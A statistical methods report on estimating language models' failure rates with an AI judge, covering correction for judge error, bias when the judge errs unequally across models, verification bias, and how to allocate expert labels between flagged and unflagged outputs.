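# How many expert labels each model needs when an AI judge compares failure rates, and how to test whether the judge errs equally on all of them

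## Why does it matter whether the judge errs equally on each model?

People who build or audit language models often need to know a model's failure rate, θ (theta), which is the share of its outputs that experts would call harmful or wrong. Examples are the share of its answers to medical questions that would endanger a patient, or the share of its replies that break a safety policy. Experts can settle each case, but they are slow and expensive, and an evaluation can include tens of thousands of outputs. Evaluators therefore give most of the work to a second AI system, the judge, which reads every output and labels it a failure or not. The share of a model's outputs that the judge flags as failures is the model's flag rate, p.

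The two rates differ because the judge misses some failures and flags some acceptable outputs. To estimate how often it makes each error, evaluators ask experts to label a validation sample, which is a small sample of the outputs the judge has marked. The usual methods treat the expert labels as the truth.

For a single model, arithmetic can largely correct for the judge's mistakes. Comparisons are more error-prone because the judge's error rates may differ between models. If the judge errs at the same rates on two models, it still flags the safer one less often. But if it misses more of one model's failures, that model looks safer than it is, and running the judge on more outputs makes the wrong answer look more certain.

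### What the judge can get right and wrong

The terms sensitivity and specificity come from medical screening, where a "positive" result means disease. In this report, a positive result means failure. Several papers on AI judges use "positive" for a correct answer, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa.

Suppose models A and B each produce 10,000 outputs and both truly fail 2% of the time, so each has 200 failures and 9,800 acceptable outputs. The judge wrongly flags acceptable outputs at the same rate for both models, but it catches 90% of A's failures and only 60% of B's, perhaps because B phrases its mistakes more smoothly.

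| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged (true positives) | 180 | 120 |
| Failures missed (false negatives) | 20 | 80 |
| Non-failures flagged (false positives) | 196 | 196 |
| Non-failures left unflagged (true negatives) | 9,604 | 9,604 |
| All flagged outputs | 376 | 316 |
| Sensitivity (Se) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity (Sp) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Youden's J | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 48% | 38% |
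| False omission rate (FOR) | 0.21% | 0.83% |

Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags (180 of 200 for A), and specificity is the share of non-failures that it leaves unflagged (9,604 of 9,800). PPV and FOR are instead calculated among outputs that received the same verdict. PPV is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures (180 of 376 for A), and FOR is the share of unflagged outputs that are true failures (20 of 9,624).

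PPV and FOR change with a model's failure rate even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If A failed 10% of the time instead of 2%, its PPV would rise from 48% to 83% and its FOR from 0.21% to 1.1%. That is why most correction methods for judges start from sensitivity and specificity.

Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses and one for a perfect judge. Accuracy is a poor substitute when failures are rare. A judge that never flagged anything would be right on 98% of A's outputs, slightly more than the real judge's 97.8%, but its J would be zero. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a less extreme example with 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the other had 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge had the higher accuracy (0.90 against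 0.85), but the first had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). The paper argues for J because it measures how much of the true difference between two models' failure rates remains in their flag rates.

### Correcting the flag rate

Flags have two origins. A share θ of the outputs are failures, and the judge flags a fraction Se of them. The remaining 1 − θ are fine, and the judge flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those by mistake. Together:

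p = θSe + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

For model A this gives 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0376, the 376 flags in the table. Collecting the terms in θ turns the equation into p = θJ + (1 − Sp), a straight line. A model that never failed would still have a flag rate of 1 − Sp, here 2%, and every extra point of true failure adds J points to the flag rate. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed the correction for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), with a confidence interval that allows for error in Se and Sp as well as in p. For A, the correction gives (0.0376 + 0.98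 − 1)/0.88 = 2%, the true rate.

The correction matters most when the condition is rare, because false positives then make up much of the positive count. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, uses the example of an HIV survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test. Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. By the paper's variance formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 uninfected people.

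The correction has limits even for one model. When J is zero, the correction's denominator is zero and the flag rate carries no information about θ. When the flag rate is lower than the judge's assumed false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught roughly a fifth of the defects. At that sensitivity, a flag rate of 10% would imply a true rate of around 50%, which the paper gives only as an order of magnitude. On the paper's main batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No choice of Se and Sp could recover those defects from a flag rate of zero.

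### One calibration for all models, or one for each

Calibration means estimating the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) from expert labels. In per-model calibration, the evaluator estimates them separately for each model. In shared calibration, the evaluator estimates them once and uses the same pair to correct every model's failure rate, which halves the number of expert labels needed for two models and cuts it to a tenth for ten.

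There is a reasonable case for estimating the judge's Se and Sp once and using them for every model. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is truly right or wrong, and that this dependence is the same in the labelled set as in the outputs under evaluation. The correction then holds even if the two sets have very different failure rates. In their simulation, true accuracy was fixed at 50% in the evaluated set and varied from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, while three other ways of using the labels gave biased estimates because they required the two sets to have the same failure rate. So a judge's Se and Sp can in principle be reused for models with different failure rates, which is not true of its PPV.

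The assumption that the judge errs equally on each model may fail. Lee and colleagues concede that length, style or prompt type may affect the judge differently across datasets, and language models differ in these same ways. Epidemiologists are stricter about this assumption. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction within each group they compare, and allow overall values of Se and Sp only when the error rates do not depend on the group. Epidemiologists call error that does depend on the group differential error.

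In the running example the judge's error is differential. Correcting B's flag rate with the judge's error rates on B gives (0.0316 + 0.98 − 1)/0.58 = 2%, which is B's true failure rate. Correcting it with the judge's error rates on A gives 0.0116/0.88 = 1.3%. An evaluator who used A's rates for both models would report that A fails 2% of the time and B 1.3%, when the two are equally bad. An ordinary significance test would not catch this mistake. If the underlying flag rates were equal, a gap as wide as 376 flags against 316 would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. The flag rates do differ, but only because the judge is less accurate on one model than on the other.

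Pooling a validation sample from both models doesn't help either. If half of the labelled failures came from each, the pooled sensitivity would be 0.75, and the corrected rates would be 2.4% for A and 1.6% for B, a slightly wider false gap than before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that, in general, a shared correction turns the difference between two models into (p_B − p_A)/J. When J is above zero, this widens the raw gap but keeps the models in the same order, so it can never reveal that the raw order was wrong.

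*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares how often pairs of reviewers, human or AI, raise the same criticism of a paper. A judge model decides whether two criticisms are the same, and the paper corrects for the judge's errors using one sensitivity (87.1%) and one specificity (96.8%) for every type of pair. The correction noticeably lowers raw rates of 5 to 8% but hardly changes a raw rate of around 20%. The paper reports that its conclusions hold with both raw and corrected rates. However, applying the same correction to every group cannot change their ranking, so this doesn't show whether the judge recognises a repeated criticism equally well when an AI wrote it.

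Unequal judge errors also affect pass/fail thresholds. To certify a model, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's error rates to convert the highest tolerable failure rate into a highest tolerable flag rate. With the judge's error rates on model A, a 2% failure limit becomes a 3.76% flag limit. Model B could fail 3% of the time and still be flagged only 3.74% of the time, just under that limit, before any allowance for sampling noise.

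### How large the error becomes

Suppose an evaluator corrects B with A's rates. The estimate is (p_B + Sp_A − 1)/J_A, and p_B is θSe_B + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp_B). Subtracting the true θ and collecting terms leaves the error:

error for B = [θ(Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − θ)(Sp_B − Sp_A)] / J_A

The formula weights the gap in the judge's sensitivity between models by the share of outputs that are failures, and the gap in specificity by the share that are not. It then divides the total by J, so a weak judge makes the result larger. Fiedler derives the same formula with "positive" meaning a correct answer.

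At θ = 2% the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, so a point of specificity counts 49 times as much as a point of sensitivity. The 30-point gap in sensitivity between A and B moves B's estimate by 0.02 × 0.30/0.88, or about 0.7 points. A one-point gap in specificity, which few evaluators would worry about, would move it by 0.98 × 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1 points. If the judge were equally sensitive to both models but had a specificity of 0.98 on A and 0.97 on B, shared calibration would put B at 3.1% instead of 2%.

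The two gaps can also cancel. If the judge's specificity on B were lower by about 0.6 points as well, it would raise 60 more false alarms, B's total would climb to 376, and the shared correction would return exactly 2% for both models. A difference in J is therefore an unreliable guide to the harm. When failures are rare, a gap in J of about 31 points can do no harm, while a one-point gap in specificity raises B's estimate from 2% to 3.1%. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J as a warning sign. In his tests on exam questions, the difference was a clear warning in biology, but in mathematics shared calibration misled even though the measured difference was compatible with zero.

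In practice, a judge's error rates can differ between models. Fiedler had two judges read the reasoning that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave on multiple-choice exam questions. The final answer was removed, and the answer key served as the truth. The judge Mistral Large left 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers unflagged but only 75% of Gemma's, a specificity gap of 24 points. On engineering questions the gap was in sensitivity, as the judge caught 80% of Qwen's wrong answers and 64% of Gemma's. In mathematics both rates were about 6 points lower on Gemma. By the formula, the specificity gap should add about 8.5 points to Gemma's estimated failure rate and the sensitivity gap should subtract about 3. Using Qwen's calibration for Gemma actually overestimated its failure rate by about 7 points, on a true rate of 26%. In biology, shared calibration made the better model look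 worse than the other.

These judges were weak (J ran from 0.09 to 0.67) and the models failed often on these tasks, so the sizes should not carry over to rare safety failures, but the pattern probably does. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) had each of eight models judged by the other seven. Overall accuracy was generally high, but J, the judges' power to separate right answers from wrong, varied much more from pair to pair. *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology* (Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues, 1980) also warns that if sensitivity and specificity change even slightly as the rate changes, the chance of detecting a change in the rate may fall dramatically.

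Calibrating the judge separately for each model removes the bias but requires labels for each one, and the correction can fail when there are too few. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrects its judge separately for each product catalogue. On the film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

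An evaluator with a fixed budget of expert labels must therefore decide how to divide them among the models and between flagged and unflagged outputs. A random 200 of B's outputs, for example, would contain about four failures, far too few to tell a sensitivity of 0.60 from one of 0.90. The evaluator must also decide whether to use one calibration for all the models. Checking whether that is justified requires labels on each model, which uses up part of the labels that sharing a calibration would save.

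## What do labels on flagged outputs reveal, and what do only unflagged outputs reveal?

How much an evaluator can learn about the judge from an expert label depends on how they chose the output to label. They can sample at random from all the model's outputs, separately from the flagged and unflagged outputs, or separately from the true failures and non-failures.

### Three ways to draw a validation sample

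A random sample is the easiest to analyse. Flagged failures, missed failures, false alarms and correct passes appear in it in roughly the same proportions as in the full set of outputs, so the evaluator can estimate every rate directly. But it contains few failures, as with the random 200 of model B's outputs. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, study a similar problem in medicine, where an algorithm searches health records for patients with a disease and clinicians check some of its verdicts by reading the charts. If 2% of patients have the disease, a random 500 charts contain about ten cases. If the algorithm catches nine of the ten, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to over 99%.

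Sampling by true label would solve this, but nobody knows which outputs are failures until an expert has read them. With 100 known failures and 100 known non-failures, the evaluator could count how many of each the judge flagged. Steinberg (2009), in *Sample size for positive and negative predictive value in diagnostic research*, notes that this design estimates sensitivity and specificity directly, but PPV only indirectly.

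The exception is a stock of known failures, for example from incident reports or from testers who provoked them on purpose. These can make the judge seem more sensitive than it is. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that studies built on known cases tend to select more clear-cut cases than those seen in ordinary practice. A judge would probably catch a larger share of known failures than of a model's everyday ones. If the judge itself found the known failures, its sensitivity on them is 100% by construction, because it flagged them all.

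Sampling by verdict needs only information the evaluator already has. The judge flagged 376 of model A's 10,000 outputs and left 9,624 unflagged, and the evaluator draws a random sample from each group. Labels on the flagged sample estimate PPV, and labels on the unflagged sample estimate FOR. Estimating sensitivity requires labels from both groups, because the judge flagged 180 of A's 200 failures and missed 20. Specificity also requires both, because each group contains non-failures.

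### What goes wrong with the raw counts

Suppose an evaluator labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from each model, then computes sensitivity and specificity as if the 200 were a random sample. These are the average results, alongside the true rates from the running example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 100 flagged outputs | 47.9 | 38.0 |
| Failures among 100 unflagged outputs | 0.2 | 0.8 |
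| Sensitivity from raw counts | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity from raw counts | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| True specificity | 98% | 98% |

In about four samples out of five, the 100 unflagged outputs of model A will contain no failures, and the raw sensitivity will be exactly 100%. The error is larger for B, which matters more for a comparison. The judge misses 40% of B's failures, yet its raw sensitivity on B is within two points of its raw sensitivity on A. An evaluator using this check would conclude that the judge treats the two models alike.

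The sample contains over a quarter of A's flagged outputs but only about one in a hundred of its unflagged ones. Missed failures occur only among unflagged outputs, so the sample misses nearly all of them. False alarms occur only among flagged outputs, so they are heavily overrepresented in the sample, which makes specificity look poor.

Alonzo's *Verification Bias* (2014) traces the name of this error to Begg and Greenes, who published an analysis and a correction in 1983 in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*. In medicine it usually arises because doctors send patients who test positive for the definitive examination, but few of those who test negative. Alonzo gives the example of a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a disease that 10% of people have. If doctors verify everyone who tests positive and a tenth of those who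 test negative, the uncorrected estimates are 98% sensitivity and 47% specificity. Bhasin and colleagues found in simulations that sensitivity is overstated more when the condition is rarer, as safety failures usually are.

### Weighting the labels

PPV and FOR survive this kind of sampling because each describes a single pile, and the labelled outputs are a random draw from that pile. The repair starts from them. Failures that the judge flagged make up a share p·PPV of all outputs, and failures that it missed make up (1 − p)·FOR. Sensitivity is the flagged part divided by the total:

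Se = p·PPV / [p·PPV + (1 − p)·FOR]

Non-failures split the same way. Correct passes are (1 − p)(1 − FOR) of all outputs and false alarms are p(1 − PPV), so

Sp = (1 − p)(1 − FOR) / [(1 − p)(1 − FOR) + p(1 − PPV)]

For A, p·PPV is 1.8% and (1 − p)·FOR is 0.2%, and the first formula returns 1.8/2.0, or 90%. This is the Begg–Greenes correction.

The denominator of the first formula, p·PPV + (1 − p)·FOR, is the failure rate θ. Expert labels on a model's flagged and unflagged outputs are therefore enough to estimate its failure rate without sensitivity or specificity. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give exactly the same answer from the weighted sensitivity and specificity. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013) compares correction through predictive values with correction through sensitivity and specificity, in simulations where the validation sample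 is separate from the main data. Correction through predictive values was more precise in every setting. Sensitivity and specificity are still worth estimating because a shared calibration reuses them across models.

Lee and colleagues' calibration requires the judge to have the same error rates on the labelled set as on the evaluated set. This can hold if the labelled outputs are sampled at random or by true label. Sampling by the judge's verdict breaks the condition, so the raw error rates from such a sample should not go into their formula.

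Weighting removes the bias, but the sample still contains few misses. In the sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from model A, each flagged label stands for 3.76 outputs and each unflagged label for about 96. If 48 of the flagged outputs are failures and none of the unflagged ones are, the weighted sensitivity is still 100%. One miss lowers it to 65%, and two lower it to 48%. The true value is 90%, and no likely sample of this size gives an estimate close to it.

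Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, make the same point about cancer screening. In their example, 500 patients have a scan, and doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 with abnormal results but only 40 of the 400 with normal ones. If those 40 biopsies find five missed cancers, the corrected sensitivity is 57%, against 91% uncorrected. Two missed cancers would give a corrected figure of 77%, one would give 87%, and none would give 100%. They also re-examine a published study of 435 women that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. A single missed case would have cut that figure to 70%. In a much larger heart study with 32 missed cases, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the sensitivity only from 65% to 68% or 62%. Model A has only 20 missed failures in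 its whole set of 10,000 outputs, fewer than the heart study found.

### How uncertain the weighted estimates are

Odds make the uncertainty easy to work out. Dividing the flagged failures by the missed ones gives

Se / (1 − Se) = p·PPV / [(1 − p)·FOR]

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum: the log-odds of Se equal the log-odds of p, plus ln PPV, minus ln FOR. If p is known, only PPV and FOR carry sampling error, and they come from separate sets of labels, so their variances add. The variance of a proportion's logarithm is roughly the variance of the proportion divided by its square. With n1 labels on flagged outputs and n0 on unflagged ones,

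variance of the log-odds of Se ≈ (1 − PPV)/(n1·PPV) + (1 − FOR)/(n0·FOR)

The same steps for specificity give

variance of the log-odds of Sp ≈ PPV/(n1·(1 − PPV)) + FOR/(n0·(1 − FOR))

A 95% interval is the estimated log-odds plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, converted back to a percentage.

The first term for Se is one over the expected number of failures in the flagged sample, minus 1/n1. The second term has the same form for the unflagged sample. For model A with 100 labels on each pile, the terms are 0.01 and 4.8, so almost all the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the few misses, if any, that the experts find in the unflagged sample. The interval around 90% would run from 11% to 99.8%, which is too wide to be useful, and the approximation is unreliable with so few misses. If the experts find none, the estimated FOR is zero and the formula is undefined.

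The variance for specificity is about 0.009, nearly all of it from the flagged labels, and the interval runs from 97.6% to 98.3%. So when failures are rare, a modest number of flagged labels is enough to estimate specificity well, while a good estimate of sensitivity depends on the unflagged ones. The next section uses these formulas to split a labeling budget between flagged and unflagged outputs.

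The flag rate p is known when the question concerns only the 10,000 outputs that the judge has read. If those outputs are a sample from a larger stream, the estimate of p has its own sampling error, which adds 1/(N·p·(1 − p)) to each variance, where N is the number of outputs the judge read. For A, this term is about 0.003, which is negligible for sensitivity but not quite negligible for specificity.

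Published intervals can be far too narrow. In a worked example by Bhasin and colleagues, an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients as cases. Clinicians check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients, and find 49 true cases among the flagged and 3 among the unflagged. The raw sensitivity is 94%, and the corrected sensitivity is 62%, which matches the weighting formula. The paper reports a 95% interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected figure, but with only three misses, the log-odds formula gives roughly 35% to 83%.

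### Recording how each output came into the sample

The weights come from the sampling fractions: 100 of 376 for A's flagged outputs and 100 of 9,624 for its unflagged ones. Without those fractions, the 200 labelled outputs cannot yield a sensitivity, however good the labels are. In general, each labelled output is weighted by one over its probability of selection, so that probability should be recorded with every label. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* gives a small example of sampling by true label. In a full study, 30 of 130 positive tests are correct, a PPV of 23%. If the researchers keep every diseased patient but only 40% of the others, about 30 of the 70 positives in the sample are correct, or 43%. Counting each non-diseased patient 2.5 times brings the PPV back to 23%.

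Selection probabilities matter even more when selection depends on more than the verdict. An evaluator might label extra outputs on a sensitive topic, or those where the judge reported low confidence. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that PPV is then biased too. Weighting each output by the inverse of its selection probability corrects the estimates, if the evaluator recorded the probabilities and none was zero.

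If the labelled outputs were not chosen at random, the correction assumes that they resemble the unlabelled ones within both the flagged and unflagged groups. Alonzo applies the Begg–Greenes formula to a study of heart scans in which 78 of 487 patients had the definitive examination. The correction lowers sensitivity from 74% to 24% and raises specificity from 65% to 94%. But doctors chose who had the examination, and patients they sent on despite a normal scan may well have had other worrying signs. If so, the correction overstates the misses. Depending on which of the 409 unexamined patients had the disease, sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

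Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, describe a more extreme case. In a prostate cancer trial, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests, and only one of them had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The Begg–Greenes formula applies his biopsy result to the other 220. The paper recommends verifying a random share of the people who test negative. This is easy with an AI judge, because the evaluator controls which outputs experts label. A random number generator has to choose the unflagged outputs, and reviewers should not add ones that caught their eye.

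### What a flagged-only check can support

Many evaluators check only the flagged outputs, since the failures seem to be there, and this is enough to draw some conclusions. If experts confirm 48% of a sample of A's 376 flagged outputs, then about 180 of the 376 are real failures and the other 196 are false alarms. The evaluator can report this corrected count and say that at least 1.8% of A's outputs are failures.

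Labels on flagged outputs cannot show how many failures the judge missed. The 9,624 unflagged outputs could contain no failures or several hundred, and the flagged labels would look the same. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, note that many validation studies of health databases report only PPV. They show that PPV and an assumed disease rate together give the ratio of sensitivity to the false-positive rate. For example, a PPV of 80% and a disease rate between 4% and 6% give a ratio between 63 and 96. The ratio alone does not determine sensitivity or the false-positive rate. The judge's ratio on Model A is 45, and a judge that caught only 45% of failures with a 1% false-positive rate would have the same ratio.

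The evaluator can estimate specificity closely by assuming that failures are rare. If A's true failure rate is at most 10%, its 196 false alarms imply a specificity between 97.8% and 98.0%. But the 10% limit is itself an assumption about how many unflagged outputs are failures.

Having experts check only the flagged outputs can make a comparison between models less accurate. The judge flagged 376 of A's outputs and 316 of B's, which made B look about 16% safer. Experts would confirm about 180 failures for A and 120 for B, which makes B look a third safer, although both models fail 2% of the time. The check removes the false alarms, but the remaining gap exists because the judge catches a larger share of A's failures than of B's, and labels on flagged outputs alone can't show this.

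Labels on the outputs that either of two judges flags are enough to compare the judges' sensitivities, provided both judge the same outputs. *Comparison of the accuracy of two tests with a confirmatory procedure* (1997) considers studies that confirm only the subjects whom either of two tests marks positive. Such studies can't estimate each test's sensitivity or specificity, but they can compare the two tests. Both judges face the same failures, so the ratio of the failures each one caught equals the ratio of their sensitivities. With one judge and two models, the number of failures may differ between the models, so the ratio of caught failures no longer depends only on the judge's sensitivities.

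### A case of wrong denominators

Even a sample that needs no weighting can give wrong error rates if the errors are divided by the wrong total. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested how three models responded to 1,440 harmful requests in English and Hausa. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked 933 responses unsafe. Two experts then labelled 270 responses, and the paper reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which it explains as the judge missing one violation in ten, and a "false positive rate" of 3.7%.

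The paper does not report the four counts, but they can be calculated from its other figures. The judge and the human labels agree on 234 responses. Of the disagreements, 26 are misses, so the other 10 are false alarms. With a precision (PPV) of 94.4%, the number of correctly flagged violations must be between 167 and 170. Only 167 also gives the paper's Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.692. The paper presents this kappa as agreement between the two experts, although it exactly matches the agreement between the judge and the human labels.

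The human labels therefore contain 193 violations and 77 safe responses. The judge missed 26 of the violations, or 13.5%. The printed 9.6% is lower because it divides those 26 by all 270 responses. The table describes the judge as "rarely too strict", but the judge flagged 10 of the 77 safe responses, or 13%. The printed 3.7% again divides by all 270.

The slip barely changes the overall estimate on this dataset. Correcting the judge's raw rate of 64.8% with either the printed or the recomputed rates gives a true unsafe rate of about 70%. Reusing the printed rates where failures are rare would cause a larger error. If the same judge read the outputs of a model that fails 2% of the time, it would flag about 14.5% of them, and correcting that with the printed rates would give an estimated failure rate of 12%.

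The paper calls the sample "random" in one place and "stratified" in another, without naming the strata. The judge flagged 66% of the 270 responses and 65% of the full set, so the raw counts are probably fair. But they pool all three models, and a smaller check suggests that the judge may not treat the models alike. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o, a second judge, rated 18% safe. Both rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe. The check appears to use 50 responses per model, so the gap for Gemini 3 Pro is four responses.

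Printing the four counts prevents this kind of confusion. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that write bug-finding programs, compares its judge with a majority of three human annotators and gives all four counts for each of six sets of 100 items. The first set has 21 items that both marked positive, 3 that only the judge did, 2 that only the humans did and 74 that neither did, so the judge found 21 of the 23 items that the humans marked positive. If an evaluator has sampled by verdict, the reader also needs each model's number of flagged and unflagged outputs in the full set.

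## How should one model's labels be split between flagged and unflagged outputs?

The best split depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. With 500 expert labels for model A, labelling 150 flagged outputs and 350 unflagged ones gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate. The best split for estimating the judge's sensitivity is 23 flagged and 477 unflagged, and for its specificity it is 477 flagged and 23 unflagged. These splits come from Neyman allocation, Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a survey among groups of people.

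### Neyman allocation

Write W1 for the flagged share of all outputs and W0 for the unflagged share. Let s1 and s0 be the standard deviations of the expert labels within each group, and n1 and n0 the numbers of labels. The estimated failure rate is the weighted sum from the previous section, p·PPV + (1 − p)·FOR, and its variance is

W1²·s1²/n1 + W0²·s0²/n0

One more flagged label lowers the first term by about W1²·s1²/n1², and one more unflagged label lowers the second by about W0²·s0²/n0². At the best split these reductions are equal, because otherwise moving a label to the group with the larger reduction would help. So W1·s1/n1 = W0·s0/n0, and each group should receive labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation.

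For a yes/no label, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of failures in the group. It peaks at 0.5 when half the outputs are failures and shrinks towards zero when nearly all or nearly none are. Among A's flagged outputs, 48% are failures, so the standard deviation is 0.50, compared with 0.046 among the unflagged ones. Labels should be split in proportion to group size times standard deviation, which is 0.0376 × 0.50 = 0.0188 for the flagged group and 0.9624 × 0.046 = 0.0438 for the unflagged group. The flagged outputs should therefore get 30% of the labels, although they make up under 4% of the total.

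With 500 labels, this split estimates A's 2% failure rate with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points. A proportional split, with 19 labels on flagged outputs and 481 on unflagged ones, gives 0.48 points. Labelling 500 random outputs gives 0.63 points, and matching this split's precision would take 2,500 random labels.

### Three aims and three splits

Sensitivity (Se) is the number of caught failures divided by all failures, caught and missed. An error in the count of missed failures changes sensitivity in proportion to Se, and an equal error in the count of caught failures changes it in proportion to 1 − Se. For model A these factors are 0.9 and 0.1, so an error in the missed count changes sensitivity nine times as much. Multiplying the flagged group's Neyman product by 0.1 and the unflagged group's by 0.9 gives 0.0019 and 0.0394, so about 5% of the labels should go to flagged outputs.

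For specificity, an error in the count of false alarms, which are all flagged, is multiplied by Sp = 0.98, while an error in the count of correct passes is multiplied by 0.02. The products become 0.0184 and 0.0009, so about 95% of the labels should go to flagged outputs.

| Aim | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Standard error of the failure rate | 95% interval for sensitivity | 95% interval for specificity |
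|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 150 | 350 | 0.28 points | 47% to 99% | 97.7% to 98.3% |
| Sensitivity | 23 | 477 | 0.44 points | 55% to 99% | 97.1% to 98.6% |
| Specificity | 477 | 23 | 0.92 points | 0% to 100% | 97.8% to 98.2% |

The intervals come from the log-odds formulas in the previous section. The sensitivity intervals are rough because they rest on at most one expected miss. A's run has only 376 flagged outputs, so an evaluator who wanted 477 would first have to run the judge on more outputs.

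Choosing the specificity split narrows specificity's already narrow interval by a few tenths of a point but makes the estimate of sensitivity useless. The 30% split gives a sensitivity variance only 31% above the minimum and a specificity interval of about ±0.3 points. It is a good starting point for an evaluator who needs all three figures for a model like A.

The failure rate itself drops out of all three splits. Take the odds of each accuracy rate, which for A are 0.90/0.10 = 9 for sensitivity and 0.98/0.02 = 49 for specificity. The best ratios of flagged to unflagged labels are then

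- √(9/49), or 3 to 7, for the failure rate
- 1 to √(9 × 49), or 1 to 21, for sensitivity
- 21 to 1 for specificity

A model that failed ten times as often would need the same splits if the judge's error rates on it were the same, but the splits change when those rates do. On model B, the judge catches only 60% of failures, so the odds of sensitivity are 1.5. The best share of labels to give flagged outputs falls to 15% for estimating the failure rate, rises to 10% for sensitivity, and falls to 90% for specificity. Using model A's 30% share to estimate B's failure rate would raise the variance by about 11%, a small penalty for not knowing the judge's error rates in advance. Evaluators often estimate those rates from a small pilot sample, which creates other problems.

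### When the unflagged sample contains no failures

The 350 unflagged labels in A's 30% split will contain 0.7 missed failures on average, and nearly half of such samples will contain none. The estimated failure rate is 1.8% if the experts find no misses, and each miss they find adds about 0.27 points. The standard error of 0.28 points still describes the average spread over many samples, but the usual interval also assumes a normal distribution, which fits poorly when the estimate moves in steps this large.

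When the experts find no misses, the formula sets the uncertainty about unflagged outputs to zero. But finding none in a sample of 350 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false omission rate of up to about 0.86%. At that upper limit, the judge would have missed 82 failures in A's run and caught 180, a sensitivity of 69%.

Neyman allocation makes this worse if the evaluator applies it to estimated rates. Suppose the evaluator labels 100 unflagged outputs in a first round and finds no failures, which will happen about four times in five. The estimated standard deviation of the unflagged group is then zero, so the rule assigns every remaining label to flagged outputs, even though the judge's misses are all among the unflagged ones.

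The remedy is to set a minimum number of unflagged labels before labeling starts. One way is to choose an upper limit for the false omission rate and divide three by it, since finding no failures in a sample of that size rules out higher rates with about 95% confidence. The minimum is 300 labels for a limit of 1% and 1,500 for a limit of 0.2%, which is close to A's actual rate.

### Lee and colleagues' rule for true labels

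Lee and colleagues derive a different split. They ask how many of the labelled outputs should be true failures and how many non-failures, with the aim of making the interval for the corrected rate as short as possible. Translated into the terms used here, their rule is

failures / non-failures ≈ [p/(1 − p)] × √[(1 − Se)/(1 − Sp)]

The rule assigns more labels to failures when the judge flags more outputs, and more to whichever kind of output the judge gets wrong more often. Model A's flag rate is 3.76%, so the first factor, the ratio of flagged to unflagged outputs, is 0.039. The second factor is √(0.10/0.02) = 2.24. Multiplying them gives 0.087, or about 11 non-failures for every failure.

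The variance formula in the same paper gives a different answer. Leaving out the sampling error in the flag rate, which a large run makes negligible, the variance of the corrected rate is

[θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m1 + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0] / J²

where m1 is the number of labelled failures and m0 the number of labelled non-failures. The same argument as for Neyman allocation then gives

m0/m1 = [(1 − θ)/θ] × √[Sp(1 − Sp)/(Se(1 − Se))]

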